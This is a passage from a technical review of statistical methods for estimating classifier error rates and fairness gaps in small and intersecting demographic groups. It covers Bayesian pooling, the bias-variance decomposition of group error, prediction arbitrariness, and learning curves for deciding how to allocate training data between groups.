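The prior from everyone else differs from the true shares by a total of 0.22, compared with 0.72 for a uniform prior, which gives each cell a quarter. The first is the better starting point, but it still understates the share of actual positives by 11 percentage points (0.31 instead of 0.42).

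The estimate's bias and variance determine when smoothing stops helping. Its bias, or average error, is λ(p′ − p)/(n + λ), where p is the group's true share, and its variance is np(1 − p)/(n + λ)². The next table applies these formulas to a group of 20 with λ = 20 and p′ = 0.80. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

| True accuracy | Typical error, raw | Bias, smoothed | Typical error, smoothed |
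|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Smoothing halves the estimation error when the group's true accuracy is the same as everyone else's. It leaves the error unchanged when the group's accuracy is about 19 points lower, and increases it when the gap is larger. The consistent gains in the experiments indicate that the groups in those two datasets did not differ by much more than 19 points, but groups in other datasets may.

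### Partial pooling across intersecting groups

A single prior from everyone else ignores that some groups resemble each other more than others. Results for women and for Black people carry some information about Black women, for instance. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, built this into a hierarchical logistic regression. If the vector s describes a group's attributes, the model is

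β, c ~ Normal(μ, σ₁)

σ₂ ~ Exponential(λ)

γ ~ Normal(β·s + c, σ₂)

P(positive outcome in the group) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ))

The coefficients β give each sex, race or nationality its own effect. The prior mean for a group's log-odds γ is the constant c plus the effects that apply to that group. The estimate of γ can depart from this mean if the group has enough data. The model estimates σ₂, the typical size of these departures, from all the groups together. A small σ₂ pools the groups strongly, while a large one leaves each group's estimate close to the rate in its own data.

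Foulds and colleagues estimated the share of positive outcomes in each group, but the same model can estimate error rates by counting wrong predictions instead. In the Adult dataset, they grouped people by every combination of race, gender and nationality (US or other). The median group had 172 people and the smallest had five. In the COMPAS dataset, they grouped people by race and gender. They summarised the differences between groups with ε, the largest absolute logarithm of the ratio between any two groups' probabilities of the same outcome. If ε is calculated from raw counts, a single group with no positive outcomes can make it infinite.

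They then calculated ε from 1% of the data and measured how much it differed from the value calculated from all the data. They used the predictions of a logistic regression for the Adult dataset and those of the COMPAS system itself for the COMPAS dataset.

| Method | Distance in Adult | Distance in COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Dirichlet smoothing | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.21 |
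| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian naive Bayes | 1.61 | 2.08 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |

A distance of 2.11 means the estimated ratio between two groups is wrong by a factor of about eight, and 0.34 means a factor of 1.4. The hierarchical model did well on both datasets, but the neural network did worse than raw counts on both, so a Bayesian model does not always improve on raw counts. The full-data value is the median of all the models' own estimates, so it is not a neutral standard.

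A second test compared how well the methods predicted group rates in held-out data. Only the hierarchical model beat both raw counts and Dirichlet smoothing in every case, though often by a small margin, and it was never the best method on any one dataset. With 10% of the Adult dataset's training data, the average prediction loss for actual incomes was 0.458 with raw counts and 0.438 with the hierarchical model.

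Later methods pool the error rates directly. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) fit a regression to the groups' raw error rates, with an indicator for each attribute value and another for each complete combination of values. A penalty on the coefficients controls how much the rates are pooled. With no penalty, the regression returns the raw rates, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same rate. They choose the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly leaving out part of the data and checking how well a regression fit to the rest predicts it.

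They tested this on hospital records of diabetes patients, with 73,988 admissions as the truth and evaluation samples of 5,000. Of the 32 groups by race, age and gender, eight had fewer than ten cases. The regression was considerably more accurate than the raw rates, above all in groups of 25 or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower while still containing the truth about as often as they should. Two older and simpler methods did about as well on accuracy. One of them, empirical Bayes, estimates a group's rate as

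m + (Z − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

where Z is the group's raw rate, s its standard error, m the average over groups and τ² the estimated variance of the true rates between groups. The other, the James–Stein estimator, shrinks all groups by the same proportion, whatever their size.

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) found in *SureMap* that when data were very scarce, the James–Stein approach often did worse than giving every group the overall average. Their prior, much like that of Foulds and colleagues, adds up an effect for each attribute and each combination of attributes. They set the size of each kind of effect by minimising an estimate of the squared error. The method matched strong competitors on single datasets and clearly beat them in some settings with intersecting groups. The gains were more consistent when several customers of the same AI developer shared their group averages, and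 results from even one additional customer helped.

### Adding unlabelled cases

An auditor often has many more cases than known outcomes. A hospital may have a model's risk score for every current patient, for example, but not yet know who will be readmitted. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) uses the unlabelled cases to make up for the lack of labels. Scores are rarely reliable as probabilities, so the method first uses the labelled cases to learn a correction for each group. The corrections come from a shared prior, which keeps the correction for a group with few labels close to the others. After correction, a score of 0.9 should mean roughly a 90% chance of a positive label, so a positive prediction at that score should be correct about 90% of the time. Averaging these chances of being correct over a group's cases estimates the model's accuracy for that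 group.

They repeatedly drew small labelled samples and compared the estimated gaps with those in the full test set. The table gives the average error of these estimates, in percentage points, for a small neural network.

| Gap and dataset | Labelled cases | Raw rates | Flat Beta prior | With unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Adult by sex | 10 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Accuracy, Adult by race | 10 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 3.9 |
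| Accuracy, German Credit by age | 10 | 34.6 | 19.8 | 5.0 |
| True positive rate, Adult by sex | 200 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| True positive rate, COMPAS by sex | 200 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.9 |

The flat prior cut the error for German Credit by more than 40%, but it helped only a little in three of the other rows and increased the error for Adult by race. This is probably because it pulls estimates unevenly towards 0.5, since ten random people from Adult include only one or two who are not White. Unlabelled cases reduced the error much more, but the resulting intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew. The correction probably has a fixed mathematical form that doesn't quite fit, and more unlabelled cases can't remove that error. The intervals from the flat Beta prior were wide but accurate.

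### When pooling hides a disparity

Pooling treats part of any unusual result as noise, so it can hide a real drop in a classifier's performance on one group. In the worked example, the group's raw accuracy of 0.60 is 20 points below the 0.80 of other groups, and the pooled estimate of 0.70 halves that gap. If the true accuracy is 0.60, the pooled estimate will still average 0.70 over repeated audits. Pooling therefore biases the estimate towards finding no gap, while raw rates can be off in either direction. Herlihy and colleagues found this effect in an audit of five commercial speech recognition systems. The raw word error rates were highest for Black men and lowest for white women, and the regression moved both towards the average.

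Pooling by attributes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a classifier does badly for women and for Black people, the model of Foulds and colleagues predicts that it will do even worse for Black women. But the model shrinks the estimate of any additional harm specific to Black women, and this kind of harm is the reason for studying intersecting groups.

One reply is to report the interval as well as the estimate, but the prior affects the interval too. In the worked example, the informative prior gives an interval from 0.55 to 0.83, so a gap of 20 points or more remains possible, and the posterior probability that the group's accuracy is below 0.80 is 93%. With a flat prior, that probability is 99% and the interval, from 0.38 to 0.78, excludes 0.80. An auditor who reports a disparity only when the interval excludes 0.80 would therefore report one with the flat prior but not with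 the informative one. Readers can judge the prior's effect only if the audit also states the raw counts and the weight of the prior.

Another reply is to let the data set the strength of pooling. If accuracies vary widely between groups, the prior should be weak. Keeping the prior mean at 0.80, the estimate for 12 correct out of 20 depends on that variation as follows:

| Standard deviation of accuracy between groups | Weight of the prior, in people | Estimate |
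|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 99 | 0.77 |
| 0.09 | 20 | 0.70 |
| 0.15 | 6 | 0.65 |

This is better than choosing the weight by habit, but it fails when one small group differs from the others. Suppose the audit also includes nine groups of 1,000 people, each with a true accuracy of 0.80. Their measured rates differ only by chance, so the empirical Bayes method of Herlihy and colleagues will estimate the variance between groups at or near zero. The small group's estimate then becomes about 0.80, which hides almost all of the gap. The formula's interval also shrinks to a few points on either side, or to nothing, so reporting it would give false reassurance. A fully Bayesian model would allow for uncertainty about the variance, but the nine similar groups would still pull its estimate of that variance down.

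Pooling doesn't always have this effect. When Foulds and colleagues applied their models to COMPAS, every model still assigned most of the probability to disparities larger than the four-fifths rule allows.

The third reply is to check against held-out data, which works well for choosing a method. Experiments of this kind by Briscoe and colleagues and by Herlihy and colleagues show that pooling reduces the error on average across groups, but they can't show that it does so for a particular group of 20. Holding back ten of the 20 people would give a rate with a standard error of about 0.15, which is too large to distinguish 0.60 from 0.70. Distinguishing them reliably would take about 170 new people from the group, and with that many the prior would hardly matter. For example, if the classifier were right about 60% of the 190 people now in the group, the Beta(16, 4) prior would give an estimate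 of 0.62.

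## How few training examples raise a group's error

Some of a classifier's errors depend on which training rows the developer happened to draw, especially for a group with few rows. Chen and colleagues separate these errors from errors with other causes, using a method they adapted from a decomposition that Pedro Domingos published in 2000.

### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine fitting the same kind of classifier to every possible training set of a given size. For people with features x, the optimal prediction y* is whichever outcome is more common among them. The main prediction ỹ is the one that most of the fitted classifiers make. Three quantities follow:

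- noise N(x): the share of people with features x whose outcome differs from y*
- bias B(x): 1 if ỹ differs from y*, and 0 if the two agree
- variance V(x): the share of classifiers whose prediction differs from ỹ

Suppose 30% of full-time nurses aged 40 earn more than $50,000. The optimal prediction for them is "no", and the noise is 0.3. If 60% of the classifiers predict "yes", the main prediction is "yes", the bias is 1 and the variance is 0.4.

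Variance adds errors where the main prediction is right and removes them where it is wrong. With only two labels, a classifier that differs from a wrong main prediction must be right. Without noise, the expected error is therefore V(x) if the main prediction is right and 1 − V(x) if it is wrong.

With noise, let d be the share of classifiers that depart from the optimal prediction. Then

expected error at x = N(x) + (1 − 2N(x)) × d

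which gives 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the nurses. If the outcome is a coin toss, N(x) is 0.5 and the second term disappears. Unstable predictions then add no errors, although they still change who receives which decision.

Averaging over the members of group a gives the group's error, and subtracting the error of group b gives the gap:

error of a = N̄ₐ + B̄ₐ + V̄ₐ

gap = (N̄ₐ − N̄_b) + (B̄ₐ − B̄_b) + (V̄ₐ − V̄_b)

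V̄ subtracts variance wherever the main prediction is wrong, and N̄ multiplies each person's noise by 1 − 2d. The same sums work for false negative rates if the averages cover only actual positives, and for false positive rates if they cover only actual negatives.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical task without noise, the main prediction is right for 90% of people in the small group, whose predictions have a variance of 0.1, and wrong for the other 10%, whose predictions have a variance of 0.3. In the large group, it is right for 95%, with a variance of 0.02, and wrong for 5%, with a variance of 0.1.

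| | Small group | Large group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Variance where the main prediction is right | 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.090 | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 | 0.071 |
| Variance where it is wrong | −0.10 × 0.3 = −0.030 | −0.05 × 0.1 = −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Expected error | 0.160 | 0.064 | 0.096 |

Bias accounts for 0.050 of the 0.096 gap and variance for 0.046. If the developer could remove all the variance and keep the main predictions, as a majority vote over many classifiers (bagging) roughly does, the errors would fall to 0.10 and 0.05, and the gap would nearly halve. But a tenth of the small group would be worse off, because every classifier would misclassify them, up from 70% of classifiers.

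### Which remedy reduces which part

More training data reduces variance, because classifiers fitted to larger samples differ less from one another. A richer model can reduce bias. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that fits a curved relationship well only over a short range. If one group lies mostly within that range and the other outside it, the model will be worse for the second group however many training examples that group has. Regularisation can increase the bias for one group, so Chen and colleagues advise against using it to improve fairness unless the bias is already as low as it can be.

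For small groups, more data can reduce bias as well as variance, because the main prediction itself depends on the size of the training set. A heavily regularised model may be able in principle to learn a separate pattern for a group, but with only ten of the group's members to learn from, it will follow the majority's pattern in nearly every training set. Its predictions for the group are then stable and often wrong, and the decomposition counts these errors as bias. Ten thousand more rows from the group would remove this bias without any change to the model, so low variance is not evidence that a group has enough data.

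Only new variables can reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise terms differ between two groups, a classifier using the same variables can have an expected gap of zero only if it has more bias or variance than the optimal classifier. Closing the gap without new variables therefore requires making avoidable errors, usually in the group that is easier to predict.

In "Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag looked for cases where new variables might help. On the Adult data, their classifier missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs but only 16% of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of the men. This may be because being a manager predicts a man's salary better than a woman's, in which case finer job categories would help. In a second study, they predicted deaths in intensive care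 from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups. They estimated that data from more patients would not reduce these errors and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories. However, part of that range is probably due to chance, because the smallest group had only 583 patients in the whole dataset, and few of them had cancer.

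### Noise estimates for men and women

Chen and colleagues used three methods to put bounds on the noise in the Adult data:

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 0.29 | at most 0.13 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

The first two methods calculate bounds from how far apart the features of high and low earners are. The third uses how often people with similar features have different incomes. All three give a higher upper bound for men, which fits the classifiers' results. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an overall error 8.5 percentage points higher for men (95% interval ±6.9 points), even though women make up only a third of the data.

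The amounts of noise are much less certain than their ordering. The Bhattacharyya bounds put the noise for men at no more than 0.040, but the nearest-neighbour bounds put it at 0.10 or more, so at least one of these must be wrong. The Mahalanobis bound for women doesn't help either, because a program that answers "no" for every woman is wrong for only about 11% of them.

Noise is hard to estimate because estimating it requires many people with the same features and known outcomes. Chen and colleagues used 105 features, so few people match exactly, and the methods must make assumptions about how outcomes vary between similar people. Without such assumptions, no estimate is sure to converge on the true noise. Bias is equally hard to measure because that requires knowing the optimal prediction, but researchers can estimate variance directly by retraining the model.

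A group with lower noise overall can still have a higher rate of one kind of error. The random forest misclassified 45% of high-earning women as low earners, compared with 39% of high-earning men. Among women, low earners greatly outnumber high earners, so a woman's features must point more strongly to a high income before "high earner" becomes the better guess.

### Training a hundred classifiers instead of one

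Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, retrained several million classifiers to see how much their predictions varied. They set aside a test set, sampled the remaining rows with replacement to make 101 training sets, and fitted one classifier to each. They then used all 101 classifiers to make predictions for the people in the test set. They repeated this with ten different splits into training and test data.

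They avoided the main prediction as a reference point because it is itself arbitrary when the classifiers split 51 to 50. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two classifiers drawn at random agree about a person. If k₀ of k classifiers predict "no" and k₁ predict "yes", it is

self-consistency = 1 − 2k₀k₁ / (k(k − 1))

An 80 to 21 split gives a self-consistency of 0.67. The lowest possible value is about 0.5, where the prediction is effectively a coin toss, and the highest is 1. In the worked example, the variance of 0.1 corresponds to a self-consistency of 0.82, and the variance of 0.3 corresponds to 0.58.

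With random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. The table gives the share of people with a self-consistency below 0.75 for three kinds of classifier.

| | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white | 23% | 62% | 54% |
| COMPAS, white | 22% | 64% | 54% |
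| Adult, women | 2% | 18% | 11% |
| Adult, men | 4% | 38% | 28% |

The choice of classifier affects stability far more here than the group does. Results are not clearly less stable for the smaller group in either dataset. White defendants make up about a third of COMPAS, and their results are about as stable as those for the rest. In Adult, results are more stable for women than for men. But even the smaller groups have roughly two thousand people or more, so the table provides little evidence about groups of fifty.

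Self-consistency doesn't depend on the true labels, so classifiers can agree perfectly and all be wrong. But *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which extends the measure to any set of competing models, proves that the models' average error sets a minimum for their average self-consistency. With many models and an average error of e, the minimum is about 1 − 2e(1 − e). Random forests misclassify 9% of women and 21% of men in Adult, so the minimum is 0.84 for women and 0.67 for men, which explains much of the difference in self-consistency between the two groups. Self-consistency rises above the minimum when the models misclassify the same people, so a highly self-consistent group may contain people whom nearly every model gets wrong.

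### Nearly equal averages

Averaged over all the classifiers, the error rates of the two groups in COMPAS were almost the same, at 33.0% for non-white and 33.2% for white defendants with logistic regression. In German Credit, Cooper and colleagues removed the rows with an ambiguous sex code, which left 690 people, about 90 of them women. They needed about a million random forests to get stable average error rates, which were 28.8% for women and 27.9% for men. Adult was one of two datasets in which the groups' error rates were not nearly equal. Cooper and colleagues concluded that most of the standard datasets are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method, and that earlier researchers had mistaken the peculiarities of a few classifiers for unfairness.

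That conclusion holds for overall error but not for the equalised odds gap. In each group, the false positive and false negative rates that they report add up to the overall error. Rates calculated separately among actual negatives and actual positives would not do so, which suggests that the reported figures are shares of the whole group. The share predicted positive is also in the results, so the usual rates can be recovered:

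| COMPAS, logistic regression | Non-white | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 33.0% | 33.2% | 0.2 |
| False positives, share of whole group | 14.7% | 12.6% | 2.1 |
| False negatives, share of whole group | 18.3% | 20.7% | 2.4 |
| False positive rate, recalculated | 29% | 21% | 8 |
| False negative rate, recalculated | 37% | 53% | 16 |

The average classifier therefore has an equalised odds gap of about 0.16. In Adult, the same recalculation reverses a gap. The reported false negatives are higher for men (11.6% against 5.3% for women), but the random forests miss about 37% of the men who are actually high earners and 46% of the women. Chen and colleagues report similar rates of 39% and 45%.

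The German Credit result is weak in a different way because its forests were all trained and tested on the same 90 or so women. A million forests can average out the effect of the training sample, but a different group of 90 women could easily have had an error rate five points higher or lower.

### Why a fair average is not enough

A bank or court uses only one of the possible classifiers. If half of them have a gap of +0.08 and half have a gap of −0.08, the average gap is zero, but whichever one is picked will treat one group worse. Chen and colleagues' expected gap can therefore be zero even when every classifier treats one group worse, because it averages the signed gaps before taking the absolute value.

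Two of the random forests that Cooper and colleagues trained on COMPAS had almost the same overall error rate, 37.4% and 37.6%, but their errors fell differently on white and non-white defendants. The first misclassified 40.5% of non-white defendants and 31.5% of white defendants, while the second misclassified 35.2% of non-white defendants and 42.2% of white defendants. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either.

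Not all of this spread comes from training. Differences in who was in the test data probably account for a good part of the extremes. The two forests had different test sets, and with sets of this size the standard error of the gap is between two and three points. The three forests that were worst for white defendants relative to non-white ones also all came from the same one of the ten splits.

Cooper and colleagues propose using all the classifiers together and making no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75. On Adult, the random forests would have been wrong for nearly 40% of the people left out, compared with 8% of the rest. Somebody else must decide the cases left out, which with random forests are 28% of men and 11% of women in Adult and more than half of all defendants in COMPAS.

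Neural networks trained on the same data still differ, because training starts from random values and processes the rows in random order. Ganesh and colleagues, whose work Zhang and Chu summarise, found that this randomness alone produces substantial differences in group fairness between training runs. Cooper and colleagues deliberately excluded this randomness, so their results leave out some of the variation a developer would see.

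### Gaps between groups assigned by coin flip

In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a difference in group size alone can produce a gap between groups. They used more than 500,000 account applications to a European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They randomly assigned each application to group A or B, so group membership was unrelated to fraud or anything else. Group B made up 50%, 10% or 1% of the applications, and they repeated the assignment ten times for each share. They trained six kinds of classifier on the first six months of data and tested them on the last two months.

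At the median, the error rates of the two groups were about equal. But when group B was very small, the results varied widely between the ten datasets, and some classifiers looked clearly unfair to A and others to B. Pombal and colleagues conclude that research focused on average fairness understates the danger of variance.

The experiment is better evidence about measurement than about learning. Only the coin flips differed between the ten datasets, so a classifier without access to the group column had the same training data each time, and its true gap was zero. When group B is 1% of the data, the test months contain roughly a dozen fraudulent applications from it. If the classifier catches half of them, the group's false negative rate has a standard error of about 0.14. Classifiers that could see the group column may also have learned coincidental patterns from it, but the results don't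 separate that effect from noise in the measured error rates.

### Retraining and confidence intervals

An ordinary confidence interval for a gap between groups treats the classifier as fixed. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, examined what happens when an auditor uses this interval to judge the population that the training data came from. They simulated people with two yes-or-no features. One feature was related to the group and the other to the outcome, so in the population the two groups had equal average chances of a positive outcome. In a small training set, the feature related to the group will often, by chance, seem to predict the outcome slightly. The classifier learns this pattern and gives the groups different average scores.

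A calculation from Rudoler and colleagues' set-up gives this accidental gap a standard deviation of about 0.05 with 100 training rows. An auditor with 250 test cases gets an interval of about ±0.06, which will often include the population's true gap of zero. With 4,000 test cases, the interval shrinks to about ±0.014 around the classifier's own gap and usually excludes zero. More test data therefore makes the auditor more likely to mistake an accident of training for a gap in the population. Rudoler and colleagues found this effect in simulations with 1,000 training sets for each setting, although the interval was still roughly correct for the classifier itself.

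Their alternative uses the outcomes in the test data to correct the classifier's average scores, with weights based on how likely each person is to belong to the group. Its intervals contained the population's gap more often than the ordinary intervals did in every setting of that simulation, but in a harder task they also contained it less often than they should when training data were scarce. On a version of the Adult dataset, the difference in average score between high-earning men and women was 0.101 for the fitted model and 0.072 after correction.

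Which of the two intervals to use depends on the question. A patient needs to know about the hospital's current model. A company that retrains its model every month, or is deciding whether to collect different data, also needs to know whether the gap will return. Rudoler and colleagues stress that a model with a gap caused by a small sample is still unfair and should not be deployed.

For yes-or-no decisions, the corrected interval is identical to the ordinary one and is valid for the population only if the classifier is already accurate near the decision threshold. A classifier trained on few examples is unlikely to meet that condition. Chen and colleagues recommend the remaining option, which is to resample the training data, retrain the classifier and measure how much the gap changes. This works poorly for very small groups, because resampling only reuses the people already in the data.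 In the earlier example of five high earners who all work for the government, every resample repeats the coincidence, and the retrained classifiers may all learn a rule that another five people would have contradicted.

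## How a group's error falls as data are added

Collecting more people avoids reusing the same few, and a learning curve can estimate beforehand how much it would help. Chen and colleagues give each group its own curve:

error = a × n^(−b) + d

Here n is the number of training rows from the group. The floor d is the error that would remain with unlimited rows, made up of noise and whatever bias more data can't remove. The constant a sets the size of the excess above the floor, and b sets how fast the excess shrinks as n grows. Halving the excess takes four times as many rows if b is 0.5 and 32 times as many if b is 0.2.

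If a group's error with n rows of data is an^(−b) + d, where d is the floor that more data can't lower, two groups with the same constants can have different errors because one has fewer rows. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 0.1, a group with 100 rows has an error of 0.20 and a group with 10,000 has an error of 0.11. Ten times as much data for both would cut the gap from 0.09 to about 0.03. If the floors differ, part of the gap is permanent, and the error curves may cross. For example, b could be 0.5 for both groups, with a = 1 and d = 0.10 for group A and a = 3 and d = 0.05 for group B. B's error is then five percentage points higher with 400 rows each, the errors are equal with 1,600 each, and A's is three points higher with 10,000 each. A gap measured at one size therefore doesn't show which group would have the higher error in a larger dataset.

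*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fitted a formula with three adjustable constants 1,648 times, each time to the errors at seven dataset sizes, and every fit converged. This only weakly supports the formula, because it can also fit seven steadily falling points that follow a different curve.

### Extrapolating to unlimited data

Chen and colleagues trained random forests on samples of different sizes from the Adult data, with 50 trials at each size. Between 1,000 and 10,000 training rows, the gap between men and women in the false negative rate fell by 40%. A random sample of 1,000 rows gives the forests only about 36 high-earning women to learn from. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 0.04 in the false negative rate and 0.08 in the false positive rate. The false positive gap was already 0.08 when they trained on 80% of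 the data, so by this estimate more rows from the same survey would not reduce it.

The predicted limits are much less certain than the 40% fall. Compare two curves:

- 1.00 × n^(−0.50) + 0.10
- 0.21 × n^(−0.13) + 0.05

With unrounded constants, they differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points between 1,000 and 10,000 rows, but their floors are five points apart. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty in a simulation where they knew the true noise.

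In one intensive-care dataset, the error of all five ethnic groups fell as the training set grew, but only some of the differences between groups shrank. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3% of the total, compared with 71% for White patients. Patients recorded as "Other" (15%) had the highest. A group's own row count clearly didn't determine its error here, partly because a single classifier learned from everybody. The error that would remain even with unlimited data probably differs between groups too, since 18% of the "Other" patients died in hospital compared with 10% of the Hispanic patients, and rarer outcomes are usually easier to get right. Death rates can't fully explain the differences, because Black patients died about as often as Hispanic patients but had a very different error rate.

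Adding data for the group with the higher error can work much better than enlarging the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues also predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them about books by women. The error was higher for books by women, and enlarging the dataset with the same mix reduced both errors but left the gap. They then kept 1,939 reviews of books by men and increased the number of reviews of books by women from a tenth of that number until the two groups were equal. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men.

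### A law with two counts

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for the data from everyone:

loss of group g = s × n_g^(−p) + t × n^(−q) + d

The group has n_g rows and the whole training set has n. "Loss" is any measure of error, and s, t and d may differ between groups. If a developer trains a separate classifier for each group, rows from other groups can't help, so t is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction, s is zero and only the total number of rows matters.

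A linear model shows where the two terms come from. Let y = β·x + c_g + noise, where x contains k features, the slopes β are the same for everyone, each group has its own intercept c_g, and the noise has variance σ². When n is much larger than k, ordinary least squares has an expected squared error in group A of about

σ² × (1 + 1/n_A + k/n)

The 1 is the noise. The 1/n_A is the error added by estimating the group's intercept, which can be estimated only from that group's rows. The k/n is the error added by estimating the slopes, which uses every row. With ten features, a group of 20 in a dataset of 1,000 has an expected error of 1.06σ². If the model were fitted to those 20 rows alone, the expected error would be more than 2σ².

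The other 980 people help this much only because the two groups have the same slopes. Each slope that differs between the groups adds roughly another 1/n_A, provided the model allows for the difference. If it doesn't, the other group's rows bias the estimated slope. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyses this case for linear models and finds that the fitted function moves towards the majority's as the minority's share falls. Allowing for differences can also harm small groups. Rolf and colleagues found that including attributes such as sex as features could make the losses of groups with very few rows rise more steeply.

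### The best share for a small group

The two-term law implies a best mix of groups for a training set of fixed size. Let γ be a group's share of the population and α its share of the training set. The average loss over the population is the sum over groups of

γ × ( s × (αn)^(−p) + t × n^(−q) + d )

Only the first term depends on the mix. At the best mix, moving a row from one group to another no longer reduces the average, so the marginal benefit of a row, which is proportional to γ × s × α^(−(p+1)), must be equal in all groups. It follows that

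α is proportional to (γ × s)^(1/(p+1))

If a group makes up 10% of the population, s is the same in both groups, and p = 1, the shares are proportional to √0.1 = 0.316 and √0.9 = 0.949. The small group should therefore supply 0.316 / 1.265 = 25% of the sample. The table shows the part of the loss that depends on the mix, in units of s/n.

| Small group's share of the sample | Its loss | Large group's loss | Population average |
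|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Oversampling the small group lowers the average error because its first rows reduce error far more than the large group's last rows. The mix that minimizes average error still leaves a gap between the groups. In this example, an equal split removes the gap, and the average error is no higher than under proportional sampling.

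The best share of 25% is sensitive to the constants. It is 14% with p = 0.2, and 40% with p = 1 and an s four times as large in the small group. The formula also assumes that every row costs the same and that the collector can choose the group. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) drops both assumptions for the simpler task of estimating averages. It finds the sampling plan that gives the largest effective sample size for a fixed budget when sources differ in price and composition.

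### Fitted constants and a pilot sample

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, using 1,240 training runs for each. The tasks were to predict whether the animal or vehicle in a photograph travels by air or land, whether a skin lesion is malignant, how many stars a reviewer gave a book, whether a student earned an online certificate, and whether a person in the Adult dataset has a high income.

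| Data and group | s | p | t | q | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, animals | 1.9 | 0.47 | 0 | – | 0.00 |
| Photographs, vehicles | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0 | – | 0.00 |
| Skin lesions, 55 and over | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0 | – | 0.00 |
| Skin lesions, under 55 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Book reviews, history | 0.16 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Book reviews, fantasy | 0.62 | 0.02 | 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
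| Online courses, secondary education or less | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Online courses, more education | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Adult, men | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

(Rolf and colleagues write the multipliers as σ² and τ² and list σ and τ. Squaring the listed values would give women in Adult an error below 1%, so the table treats them as the multipliers themselves.)

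For the photographs, only a group's own count mattered. In the last three datasets, the total count had the larger multiplier and the faster decline. But the individual constants mean little. For women in Adult, ten times as many women would lower the first term by only 4%, so it acts as a floor even though the fitted floor is zero. When the classifier could also use sex as a feature, the fitted floor was 0.055, yet the two fits predict almost the same error for women, 7.1% and 7.2%, with 1,000 women among 10,000 people. For the photographs, the reported standard deviation of t exceeded a million. Rolf and colleagues warn against basing decisions on these estimates. The exponents differ between groups, which contradicts an assumption behind the allocation formula.

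The average loss changed little over a wide range of mixes, but each group's loss could change considerably. A developer can therefore often choose a mix that favours the worse-off group without raising the average loss much. Rolf and colleagues tested whether they could find such a mix using a small pilot sample. They fitted the law to 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews, chose the mix with the lowest predicted loss for the worse-off genre, and drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews.

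Over ten trials, this mix gave the worse-off genre a lower average loss than either an equal split or the population's own mix, which is 38% history, and the population's loss was no higher. Single pilots were much less dependable, with the recommended share of history for 40,000 new reviews ranging from almost 0% to 82%. The best share in hindsight was 7%, or between 1% and 6% with fewer new reviews. The worse-off genre gained most when nearly all the data came from fantasy, so an equal split isn't always the best way to help the group with the higher error.

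More data can also make a classifier worse, which the law does not allow for. Rolf and colleagues found an example in the skin images, where one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign and easy to identify by coloured dots. When they left this study out of the training data, the AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

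### Groups that gain nothing from a larger share

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, kept the amount of training data fixed and raised one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They took models trained on a random sample of the same data and fine-tuned them on each mix. The table shows how many percentage points a group's balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, rose over that range. These figures come from straight lines fitted to the results and are averaged over both groups.

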